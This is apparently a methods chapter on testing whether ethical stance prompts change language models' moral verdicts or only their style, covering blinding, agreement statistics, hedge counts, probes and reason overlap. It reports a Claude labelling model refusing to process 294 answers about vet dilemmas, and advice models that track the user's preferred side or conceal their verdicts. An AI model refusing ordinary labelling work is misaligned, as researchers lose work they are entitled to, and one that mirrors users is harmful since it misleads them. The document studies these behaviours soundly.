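An experimenter can check the blinding by asking the readers, after they have labelled every answer, to guess which prompt produced each one. With 100 answers, half from each condition, someone guessing at random will usually get between 40 and 60 right. Readers who get 80 right can tell the conditions apart, but if the stance prompt changes verdicts, they may have used the verdict rather than the style. The experimenter can rule this out by scoring the guesses separately among answers with the same verdict.

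A reader who recognizes the prompt may still record every verdict correctly. The experimenter can check this by mixing in answers whose verdict is already known. The plain answer about the cat and the one in a wise advisor's voice both clear the person, so a good reader should label both B. If readers label 1% of the plain answers and 5% of the wise-sounding ones "no commitment", the stance prompt will appear to add four percentage points of abstention even if it adds none.

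Another remedy is to have a model reduce each answer to one plain sentence before the readers see it. This removes most of the style, but the model then determines whether "you were probably not in the wrong" becomes "you were not in the wrong". That judgment is the hardest part of the reader's job, so the model's rewrites need the same checks as the readers' decisions.

### Huang's free-text decisions

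Huang ran the largest test of transcription on moral dilemmas, alongside the crossed yes/no forms. The models read a dilemma and then one of twelve requests for a decision. One request began "You must decide. What would you do?" and included an instruction not to answer with yes, no or a letter. The experiment covered 21 of the 23 model configurations and produced 23,035 answers. A Claude model and a GPT model labeled each answer as the greater-good course, the rule-keeping course or neither.

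Both readers recorded the same committed verdict for 97.5% of the answers. Among the 22,741 answers that both labelled, they agreed on 99.3%. In all 159 disagreements, one reader found a committed verdict and the other found none.

Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

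Huang's readers agreed on 99.3% of the answers. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 52%. This gives a κ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Only some of the other 2.5% of answers were abstentions. The Claude reader refused to process 294 answers, all about the two dilemmas involving a vet, but the GPT reader found a verdict in 291 of them. Only 111 answers contained no commitment according to both readers. The abstention rate is therefore 0.5% of the answers that both readers labelled, or 1.2% if the 159 disputed answers are included.

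Huang also tested the readers. Swapping the order in which they saw the two courses reversed no verdicts in more than 2,200 comparisons per reader, and using neutral labels reversed none in more than 1,100. Huang then chose 120 answers, most of them difficult, and labelled them without seeing the models' labels.

| Comparison on the difficult answers | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and the Claude reader | 87.9% | 0.80 |
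| Huang and the GPT reader | 78.3% | 0.66 |
| Huang's first and second readings of 25 answers | 88.0% | 0.80 |

Almost all of these disagreements were about whether an answer committed to a verdict. Huang and the GPT reader recorded opposite verdicts for one answer, which Huang judged noncommittal on a second reading. Even a single reader does not always classify the same answer the same way twice.

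So if the transcribed verdict changes from one course to the other under a stance prompt, that is strong evidence of a flip, while a small rise in abstention is much weaker evidence. The readers might still do worse on answers written in a wise advisor's voice.

For a typical model, the transcribed verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with its ratings of the same dilemmas.

### Free-text answers about everyday quarrels

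Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results from posts on r/AmItheAsshole were much less settled. In their free-text condition, the models received only the post, without instructions or a list of verdicts. Another model sorted the replies into the study's five categories. It found no verdict in 21.0% of replies, compared with 2.0% when the instructions were in the system prompt and 0.2% when the models had to give an explanation before choosing a label. The share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% under the standard instructions to 9.2%. Of the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed the narrator.

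Two people also classified a sample of 100 replies in which ambiguous ones were overrepresented. They agreed on 66.1% of the five-way labels (κ = 0.57). When the only question was whether the narrator was at fault, they agreed on 88.7% (κ = 0.76). Many of their disagreements were about whether a reply blamed only the narrator or everyone, and whether it cleared everyone or gave no verdict.

| | Huang | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
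|---|---|---|
| What the model received | A dilemma and a request for a decision | A forum post |
| What the reader recorded | One of two courses, or no commitment | One of four ways to assign blame, or no verdict |
| Who the two readers were | Two models | Two people |
| Which answers they compared | Almost all | A sample with extra ambiguous replies |
| How often they agreed | 99.3% | 66.1% |

The gap in agreement is therefore weak evidence on whether models read better than people. Huang's models had to choose one course of action, and that choice is usually clear from the text. A reply to a forum post can comfort the writer, suggest talking to the flatmate and mildly criticize both of them, so a reader has to decide how much criticism amounts to blame.

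The model that sorted the replies was also less reliable than the two people. It labeled 40% of the sampled replies as having no verdict, while the people labeled 15% and 19% that way. Its five-way labels matched one person's only 47.5% of the time and the other's only 55.9%. The true share of replies without a verdict may therefore be well below 21.0%.

The meaning of the fifth category also changed. Under the standard instructions, a model chose it if the post lacked details needed for a judgment. Under the instructions for sorting free text, it covered replies that gave advice or a summary without a moral judgment. Part of the rise from 2.0% to 21.0% may come from this new definition.

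The fall in blame is better supported. The sorting instructions counted a reply that "takes the narrator's side" as clearing the narrator, which could turn sympathy into a verdict. But the model agreed closely with the people on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault (κ between 0.79 and 0.90). Much of the drop from 38.2% to 9.2% is therefore probably real, and it happened without any ethical instruction. Anyone who compared forced choices under the bare question with free text under a wise-advisor prompt might wrongly credit the whole drop to the prompt.

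How often a model abstains depends on how it is allowed to answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could either choose which patient should receive a transplant or flip a coin. They rarely expressed indecision, and did so far less often than people. A model that seldom picks an explicit "undecided" option may still avoid a verdict when it can write freely, so abstention rates measured in one format cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

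The number of abstentions also depends on the rule for counting them. Himmelreich counted 436 replies to the trolley problem as refusals under a strict rule. Under a looser one, 299 of these moved to the "other" category because they went on to discuss the dilemma, though none chose an answer. If an experimenter reported only refusals, a stance prompt could appear to reduce abstention when it had only replaced short refusals with long discussions that reached no verdict. The reader can avoid this by recording whether there is a verdict separately from whether the model declined to give one.

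### Hidden verdicts and missing verdicts

Suppose a model without a stance prompt tells the person with the cat that they were not in the wrong. With a wise-advisor prompt, it writes about trust and friendship and ends, "Only you can decide whether you owe her an apology." A reader would record that the second answer doesn't commit to a verdict. The prompt may have left the model without a settled verdict, or the model may still have one that it would give if it had to choose.

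A forced choice with the wise-advisor prompt still in place can help tell these apart. If the model clears the person in 19 of 20 runs, the hedging hid a verdict that had not changed. If it clears them in 10, the hedging replaced the verdict. If it faults them in 19, the prompt reversed the verdict and hid the new one, which comparing the free-text answers alone would have missed.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, applied a similar comparison to 220 contested questions and six models. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each model first had to choose between two sides, six times per question. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned towards one side or the other and said, "Help me think this through."

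Two models scored every reply from −4 for full support of one side to +4 for full support of the other. Pradhan and colleagues averaged the two scores and set the sign so that a positive number always supported the side the model had picked. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and s₂ the score when the user leans away from it, then:

own influence: m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence: d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

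Suppose a model picks lending money to a brother over refusing. If its advice scores +3 for a user who wants to lend and −1 for a user who wants to refuse, then m = 1 and d = 2. The advice mostly follows the user but leans somewhat towards lending. The table adds three extreme cases.

| User wants to lend | User wants to refuse | m | d | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mostly follows the user, with a pull towards lending |
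| +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | Follows the user completely |
| +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 | Supports lending whatever the user wants |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Supports neither side |

In the study's public-policy questions, the user passed on a question that someone else had asked. The models treated it very differently:

| Model | m | d | Replies with no verdict | Average strength of the forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
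| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 3.37 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 2.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 2.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 1.96 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 3.03 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, both gave advice without reaching a verdict in about 88% of their replies. When they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse's advice generally leaves out a strong position, while Sonnet's leaves out a weak one.

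The contrast between 73% and 4% probably exaggerates the difference, because it depends on the cutoff for a strong position. Sonnet's forced choices averaged 1.96, labeled moderate support on the scale, and Muse's averaged 3.03. Sonnet's hedging may therefore also have hidden some verdicts, though weaker ones. Hiding a verdict is not necessarily a fault, since there may be good reasons for a model to withhold its opinion on student debt. Pradhan and colleagues do not say how much of its opinion a model should express.

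An answer can also favour one side without openly disagreeing with the user. When a user leaned towards thanking a group by replying to everyone on an email, Sonnet called that preference "worth reconsidering" and listed the drawbacks. When the user leaned against it, Sonnet wrote that their instinct was "generally right". Both replies scored 2.5 points in favour of not replying to everyone. A reader who had to choose between A, B and no commitment might have labelled such replies as abstentions, but the graded score shows which side they favour.

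The graded score, however, mixes the verdict with how firmly the answer supports it. If a wise-advisor prompt lowered a score from +4 to +2, the model would have become less firm without changing sides. An experimenter who uses this scale should count changes of sign separately from changes of size.

Pradhan and colleagues did not test stance prompts, but m and d would suit a test of an impartial-spectator prompt. A spectator should give the same verdict whichever answer the user hopes for, so the prompt should lower d. Abstaining would also lower d, as it did for Sonnet and Muse, so the test should also measure the share of replies that give no verdict.

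### What the judges could see

The paper's main text and appendix differ on what the judges saw. According to the main text, they saw the original prompt, the two sides and the reply, but not which model wrote the reply or which condition it came from. The original prompt would have revealed the condition, since some prompts asked for advice and others for the strongest argument for one side. The full instructions in the appendix show that the judges scoring support saw only the question, the two sides and the reply. A separate check for refused or incomplete replies used the original prompt. It also excluded replies like "I agree with your view", whose direction the scoring judges could not have known without the prompt.

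Another pair of models, which saw only the question and the reply, labeled whether each reply reached a verdict. This is good blinding for a test of hedging, because the models could not learn the user's side from the prompt and assume that the reply supported it.

The replies still contained clues to which model wrote them and which side the user took. On some policy questions, Sonnet began every reply by offering to "pressure-test" the user's view, and Grok began every one with "No." Phrases like "your instinct is reasonable" revealed the user's side. The judges had instructions to ignore style and confidence and not to confuse the user's position with the reply's, but instructions cannot guarantee that they did so.

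The two scoring judges agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98 and 97.7% of their scores within one point of each other. But two models can make the same mistakes, and Pradhan and colleagues had no human labels to check the scores against. One judge was a Claude model and the other a GPT model, so each also scored replies from its own family.

### What a probe can add

A forced choice may create the position it is supposed to reveal. To look for other evidence, Pradhan and colleagues examined the three open-weight models (models whose internal values anyone can download and inspect), which were Ministral, Qwen and Muse. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from those numbers:

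p = σ(w · h + c)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, c is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The probe had to predict whether the user's stated view matched the side the model had picked in the forced choice. It used activations from before the model began its reply, and the researchers tested it on questions outside its training data.

The clearest result came from Ministral, whose policy advice followed the user closely, with d at 3.04 and m at only 0.30. The probe still identified Ministral's chosen side with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. The model's activations therefore contained information about its own choice even when its advice barely reflected that choice.

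This does not show that Ministral believed anything or that the information affected its advice. The probe was trained on forced choices, so it cannot show whether those choices express a real view. It may also have learned something that usually accompanies the model's choice, such as whether a statement sounds like something a typical AI assistant would say, as the researchers acknowledge. Probes trained on some subjects also worked on others, so they are less likely to have learned only the topics.

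To test whether the information affects the advice, Pradhan and colleagues pushed the activations away from the model's own side while it read the prompt and replied. Qwen's average score moved from +1.29 to −1.76, so its advice changed sides. An equally strong push in a random direction had little effect. But removing the original direction left the advice unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the information in more than one place. Alternatively, a strong push may change advice that does not normally depend on this direction.

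Ministral's advice also changed sides, although about half of its replies became garbled at full strength. Muse's advice barely changed, and its position was the hardest for a probe to read. The evidence that Muse hides strong policy views therefore comes mostly from its forced choices.

With an open-weight model, an experimenter could train a probe to predict the verdict from activations recorded without a stance prompt, then apply it to the same dilemmas with the prompt added. If the model abstained in its answers while the probe still predicted the old verdict, this would suggest that the verdict was hidden. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, because the stance prompt also changes the activations and may make the probe inaccurate without changing the verdict. Training a second probe on forced choices made under the stance prompt would help to distinguish a changed verdict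 from an inaccurate probe.

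## Measuring changes in wording, length and reasons

If a stance prompt leaves every verdict unchanged, it may have changed only the style of the answers, or it may have had no effect. An experimenter can tell these apart by measuring style. If the verdicts pass an equivalence test and the wording clearly changes, the results are positive evidence that only the style changed. Measuring style requires the same pairing by dilemma, reruns and control prompts as comparing verdicts.

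### Hedges and boosters

The simplest measure is the word count. The other measures depend on it, because a longer answer usually contains more of everything, including hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore scored the explanations in their study of everyday quarrels per 100 words. They counted hedges, such as "perhaps", "seems" and "might", and boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" and "definitely":

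net score = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words

A negative score means hedges outnumber boosters. A model might answer a question in 120 words without a wise-advisor prompt and in 300 words with one.

| Measure | Without the stance prompt | With the stance prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 120 | 300 |
| Hedges | 3 | 6 |
| Boosters | 1 | 1 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Boosters per 100 words | 0.83 | 0.33 |
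| Net score | −1.67 | −1.67 |

The number of hedges doubles and the net score stays the same, but both hedges and boosters become rarer relative to the length of the answer. An experimenter who reported only the hedge count would conclude that the prompt made the model more tentative, and one who reported only the net score would conclude that it changed nothing. It is best to report the number of words, hedges and boosters.

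Scores for single answers are also unstable. Removing one hedge from the 120-word answer would halve its net score to −0.83. For this reason, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out explanations of fewer than 20 words and averaged the rest over thousands of cases. With that many cases, even tiny differences become detectable. Retelling a quarrel in the third person raised the net score by 0.082, which is about one extra booster, or one hedge fewer, per 1,200 words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe this as a substantial shift towards confident language, though each explanation was only a paragraph long.

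### What word lists miss

The result also depends on which words are on the list. *Who Flips?* (2026), which studies how models respond to counterarguments, counts "however", "but" and "while" as hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out "however" and "while" because they organize a text without making it less certain. The answer that blames the person with the cat says the cat came to no harm, "but your flatmate trusted you to be there". It contains no hedges on the second list but one on the first, even though its verdict is firm.

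The software in *Who Flips?* also looks for strings of letters instead of whole words, so it would find "though" inside "thoughtful" and "but" inside "contribute". If a stance prompt asked for a thoughtful answer and the model repeated "thoughtful", the hedge count would rise even if the model hedged no more than before.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from their list of hedges after checking 200 examples by hand and finding no real hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest described somebody's feelings or conduct as reasonable. A wise advisor is likely to use these words often, so counting them as hedges would misclassify sympathy as doubt.

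Even a careful word list produces miscounts. The wise-sounding answer about the cat suggests looking back on the weekend "as a kind stranger might". That "might" softens nothing, but it counts as much as the "probably" in "You were probably not in the wrong". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's software ignores any marker within three words after a word like "not", so that "not clearly" does not count as a booster. The same rule would discard "perhaps", a real hedge, in "She did not say, so perhaps she forgot."

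The most serious thing the word lists miss is a caveat that reverses the advice. "You were not in the wrong, unless the cat needed medicine that weekend" contains no word from either list. If the person has already said that the cat needed medicine then, the answer in effect means they were in the wrong. To catch this, a reader should mark the sentence that states the verdict and record any condition attached to it. The experimenter can then count hedges in that sentence separately from hedges elsewhere.

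Hedges also don't show that a model has thought carefully. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote before their verdicts. QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but it took a side in the first third of its analysis in 68% of cases and seriously tested its conclusion in only 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a side that early in 51% of cases and seriously tested its conclusion in 50%. Another model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with people on what counted as a serious test (κ = 0.58), but the gap between 14% and 50% is large. A stance prompt may therefore add "but wait" and "perhaps" to a model's reasoning without changing much else about it.

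### Modal verbs, layout, indirectness and borrowed words

An experimenter should count modal verbs that express obligation ("must" and "should") separately from those that express possibility ("can", "may" and "might"). A prompt could increase both by making the model give more instructions and mention more options. Layout features such as headings, bullet points, numbered items and bold words are also easy to count.

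A reader has to score indirectness, because it depends on the force of a whole sentence. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* defines it as softening criticism or guidance. Readers can differ widely in how much softening they count as indirect, so the same reader should score the answers from every condition.

The last measure is how often the answer uses words from the prompt. For an impartial-spectator prompt, the experimenter can list distinctive words such as "impartial", "spectator" and "stake", leaving out any that also occur in the dilemma, and count them per 100 words in answers given with and without the prompt. A higher rate with the prompt shows that the model picked up its vocabulary, which can happen without any change in the verdict.

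When a study tests many features, some will appear to change by chance. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tracked 101 features of a model's answers as they trained it and corrected for the number of tests. They also repeated the training in two variants and focused on the 58 features that changed in the same direction every time.

In their results, the use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, but by only 0.26 after they adjusted for answer length. Most of the rise was therefore associated with longer answers.

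### A model that became more decisive but no fairer

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether rewarding good arguments would improve a model's moral judgment. They trained the model rather than prompting it, so their results cannot show what a stance prompt would do, but they do show how far style and judgment can change independently.

The team took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A logic program checked that the person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, then argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged, in pairs, which argued better. It judged every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its preference changed with the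 order. Training then made answers like the winners more likely.

The answers became more like pronouncements, with shorter sentences, fewer uses of "because" and "though", and more of "must" and "should". This happened under all five frameworks, so the model had learned a way of arguing rather than a particular ethical doctrine. The team then tested the model on questions unlike those in its training.

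| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Clears both parties to a quarrel when each tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model still sided with whoever told the story in almost as many quarrels as before, and it became slightly worse at fables, even though its judgments look clearer and steadier in the first two rows. The fall of 3.1 points on fables is small, though probably not due to chance (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8 points), and finding the moral of a fable is a different skill from advising someone. The third row, which comes from the two-sided quarrels in *ELEPHANT* and barely changed, is better evidence that the model had become no fairer.

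The trained model scored its own answers for indirectness and framing, so the team had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, score them again. Gemma marked 11.2% of answers as giving indirect advice before training and 0.6% after, and 54.3% as accepting the user's framing before and 58.6% after. Both measures changed in the same direction under either scorer, but the two scorers' rates for accepting the user's framing differed by a factor of ten. Using one scorer for answers without a stance prompt and the other for answers with one could therefore produce a large false effect.

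The other three measures needed no scorer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, but both variants also made the model steadier without making it less likely to clear both parties.

In one comparison that used prompts, the team gave the original model four sample questions with answers before each new question. With randomly chosen samples, indirect advice fell to 1.0% and order changed only 4.3% of verdicts, but the model cleared both parties in 48.8% of quarrels and accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts. With samples chosen to discourage siding with the user, it cleared both parties in only 26.8% of quarrels. So a prompt can change a model's judgments as well as its style, though these samples showed the model what kind of verdict to give, which a stance prompt does not do. Not all the effects were good, since the model accepted the user's framing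 in 29.0% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5.

### The same verdict for better reasons

A stance prompt might also improve an answer without changing its verdict. Suppose a model still tells the person with the cat that they were not in the wrong, but now explains that the flatmate had no chance to make other arrangements because nobody told her. The person learns why the flatmate is angry and can talk to her about it. This is more than a change of style, but a count of flips would not record it.

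Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a broader version of this criticism in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, but only 33 asked for a justification, and 27 scored the quality of the reasoning. Most compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually from people. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is often no single right verdict to match.

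They propose that a model should be reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society ask of each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. By this standard, a stance prompt could make a model a better advisor without reversing any of its verdicts.

But a justification may sound better without being better. Snoswell and colleagues warn against "appealing verbiage" that merely resembles a human argument. None of the papers they surveyed tested whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict. Google DeepMind's training results are another reason for caution. On pairs of arguments where people's preferences were strongest, the small Gemma model agreed with them 93% of the time, excluding pairs on which it was undecided. Its preferences were therefore fairly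 similar to people's, but training on the model's preferences did not improve its moral judgments.

### A five-part test of moral competence

Asking for reasons in parts lets researchers examine them in more detail. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) uses five questions, which the table applies to the cat.

| Part | What the model must do | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
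| Features | Find the facts that matter morally | The promise, the cat's food and water, the silence about leaving |
| Weights | Divide 100 points among them | 20, 50 and 30 |
| Reasons | Explain why each one matters | The silence kept the flatmate from making other plans |
| Synthesis | Reach an overall judgment | Not in the wrong, but should have told her |
| Missing information | Say what else it would help to know | Whether the cat needs medicine |

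The weights are especially useful for testing a stance prompt because they can show changes too small to alter the verdict. If the bare question gives weights of 20, 70 and 10, and the impartial-spectator prompt gives 20, 50 and 30, then 20 points have moved from the cat's welfare to the silence. The verdict may be the same under both prompts, even though the reported weight on the flatmate's complaint has risen. Rerunning the bare question would show whether the weights vary that much without a change of prompt.

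Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people in two experiments. In the first, 590 raters saw pairs of answers to 12 published dilemmas and chose the better answer on each of the five parts. GPT-4o beat people without training in philosophy on every part except synthesis. The second experiment added professional philosophers to the comparison, and its 586 raters judged answers to 12 new stories that mixed important facts with irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than people without training in philosophy at finding the important facts.

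The researchers estimated these differences with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many paired comparisons into a score for each contestant. The chance that one contestant beats another is σ(difference between their scores), where σ is the curve Huang used for forced choices. In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.33 higher than the people at finding the important facts, which gives it a 58% chance of winning a comparison. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 lower than the people, which gives it a 41% chance. Both gaps are modest, and all six models are now old.

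The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma but used each model's first answer, so the human scores are probably higher than a typical person's would be. In the second experiment, the models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, but they were weaker at noticing what mattered. A single score for moral reasoning would have hidden that weakness. Stance prompts should therefore be tested on some stories with irrelevant details, because helping a model find the flatmate's side in a messy account is more useful than helping it discuss a side already named in the question.

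Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between people and models may have influenced the raters. They suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, so that all the answers share one style.

### Scoring reasons apart from their presentation

Broad quality ratings do not separate reasons from presentation well. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, had GPT-4o rate seven models on analytic quality, breadth, depth, consistency and decisiveness. Their definition of analytic quality includes clarity as well as rigour, so a prompt that made an answer easier to follow could raise the score without adding a reason. The seven models also ranked in the same order for quality of reasoning as for reliability and clarity of conclusions. Models that reason better may also be more decisive,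 or GPT-4o's overall assessment of each model may have influenced every rating.

*MoReBench* uses narrower questions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 for each scenario, and a model decides whether an answer meets each one. Meeting a criterion for harmful or mistaken content lowers the score. To check that the criteria did not favour one verdict, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, so good reasoning earned about the same score whichever conclusion it supported.

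Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a corrected score:

corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

Correcting scores for length can reverse a result. If answers to the bare question average 500 characters and score 0.30, their corrected score is 0.60. If answers with a stance prompt average 1,500 characters and score 0.60, their corrected score is 0.40. The longer answers meet more criteria but use more words for each. Neither figure shows whether the ethical instruction helped. A control prompt that asks for an answer of about 1,500 characters would be more informative, because the lengths would match without correction.

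The considerations a model mentions also depend on the form of the request. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list criteria for a good answer, as the philosophers had done, instead of answering. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations, while its ordinary answers scored 70.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 86.2% and 53.5%. A consideration missing from an answer may therefore be one the model could easily have named.

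Zhu and Lazar see this as evidence that models reason better than *MoReBench* suggested. But Llama's lists also covered more than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 83.6%, so listing considerations may be too easy a task to separate strong reasoners from weak ones. A test of stance prompts could therefore include the instruction "List every consideration that bears on this question, then answer" as another control. If that instruction adds as many reasons as the wise-advisor prompt does, the added reasons are not due to the prompt's mention of wisdom.

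To compare the reasons in two answers, an experimenter can reduce each answer to a list of plain considerations. A reader copies out every distinct fact or principle that the answer uses to support or qualify its verdict, leaving out the tone and any repetition. Zhu and Lazar did something similar with their criteria. They turned "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" into "Does the response consider the stakeholders affected", but they kept words such as "not" and "should", which affect the meaning. A second reader, who does not know the verdict or the prompt, can then match the lists. The overlap is:

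overlap = considerations in both answers / considerations in either answer

The plain answer about the cat gives two reasons: the cat had enough food and water, and it came to no harm. The wise-sounding answer gives the same two, so the overlap is 1, and its extra 27 words add no reasons. The answer that finds the person at fault adds the flatmate's trust and the failure to tell her, so it shares two of four reasons with the plain answer, an overlap of 0.5. Other cases need more judgment. One answer says the person kept a promise to see that "the cat had what it needed", and a reader has to decide whether this repeats the point about food and water.

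A model rarely gives exactly the same reasons twice, so the overlap needs its own noise floor. If the overlap averages 0.60 between two runs of the bare question and 0.58 between a bare run and a stance run, the prompt has hardly changed the reasons.

Reasons may well change more often than verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared answers from five model families with and without extended reasoning. In all five, the ethical framework the model named for its answer changed more often than the verdict. With GPT-5.5, the framework changed in 11% of scenarios and the verdict in 6%. But a label with several possible values is more likely to change by chance than a verdict with two. A model can also label the same argument "utilitarian" in one answer and "care ethics" in another.

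A list of considerations shows what an answer mentions, but the model may mention a consideration without giving it any weight. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a reason is valuable only if the agent would treat it as equally binding in similar cases. An experimenter can test whether a model does so by changing the fact the reason relies on. The next table gives invented results for two versions of the cat story.

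| Share of runs that fault the person | Flatmate not told | Flatmate told beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stance prompt | 30% | 30% |
| With the stance prompt | 30% | 10% |

In the original story, where the flatmate was not told, the prompt makes no difference to the verdicts. Telling her beforehand also makes no difference without the prompt, but with the prompt it lowers the share by 20 points. If the answers with the prompt also say that the silence was wrong, that reason now has some influence on the verdict. If both rows had stayed at 30%, the same words about trust and honesty would have been only a change in style.

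## How style sways human and model raters

Asking people to rate answers for wisdom or ethics is simpler than counting hedges and listing considerations, but a single score doesn't show whether a rater responded to the verdict, the reasons or the style. Suppose raters give the plain answer about the cat 5.0 out of 7 for wisdom and an answer written with an impartial-spectator prompt 5.4. If the second answer also has a new verdict, the experimenter may conclude that the prompt led the model to a wiser one. But raters could give the same scores if they disliked the new verdict and liked the style.

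### What blinded raters prefer

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the raters did not know a computer was involved. They chose which author seemed more virtuous, more intelligent and so on, or stated no preference. GPT-4 led on seven of ten qualities. Its lead was largest for intelligence, and it had no lead for compassion.

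In one pair, both passages condemn a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint. The student writes that the man "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 cites the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". The shared verdict cannot explain a preference for either passage. GPT-4 may have given better reasons, or raters may have taken its formal vocabulary as a sign of intelligence. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style.

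In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) later compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not more nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

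Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. The raters included members of the public, business students, academics and clergy. They rated GPT-4's and Appiah's replies similarly for usefulness, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). But when they had to choose between two replies, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

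The two studies used different models and asked raters different questions, and one sample reply cannot convey everything about how a person writes. The results therefore don't establish that style produced GPT-4o's lead in the earlier study, or that matching the style removed most of it. A usefulness rating also doesn't record whether the two replies recommended the same thing.

Asking separately about a verdict and its reasons helps only if the experimenter also scores the answers separately. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people whether they agreed with a moral judgment and whether they agreed with its justification, then averaged the two answers. A person who accepted only the judgment scored 0.5, the same as a person who accepted only the justification.

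### Ratings and persuasion can come apart

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people advice on the footbridge dilemma, either for or against pushing the man. Whichever verdict they received, some people read only ChatGPT's recommendation, while others also read its argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. The plausibility ratings in the table come only from people who followed the advice.

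| Advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to | Plausibility, from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 4.31 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 3.49 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 3.79 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 3.13 |

The recommendation changed the share of people who approved by 43 to 59 percentage points, and adding an argument made no significant difference. Yet the argument raised plausibility ratings by 0.82 points for ChatGPT and 0.66 for the moral advisor. An experimenter who had only those ratings might conclude that the argument was responsible for much of the persuasion.

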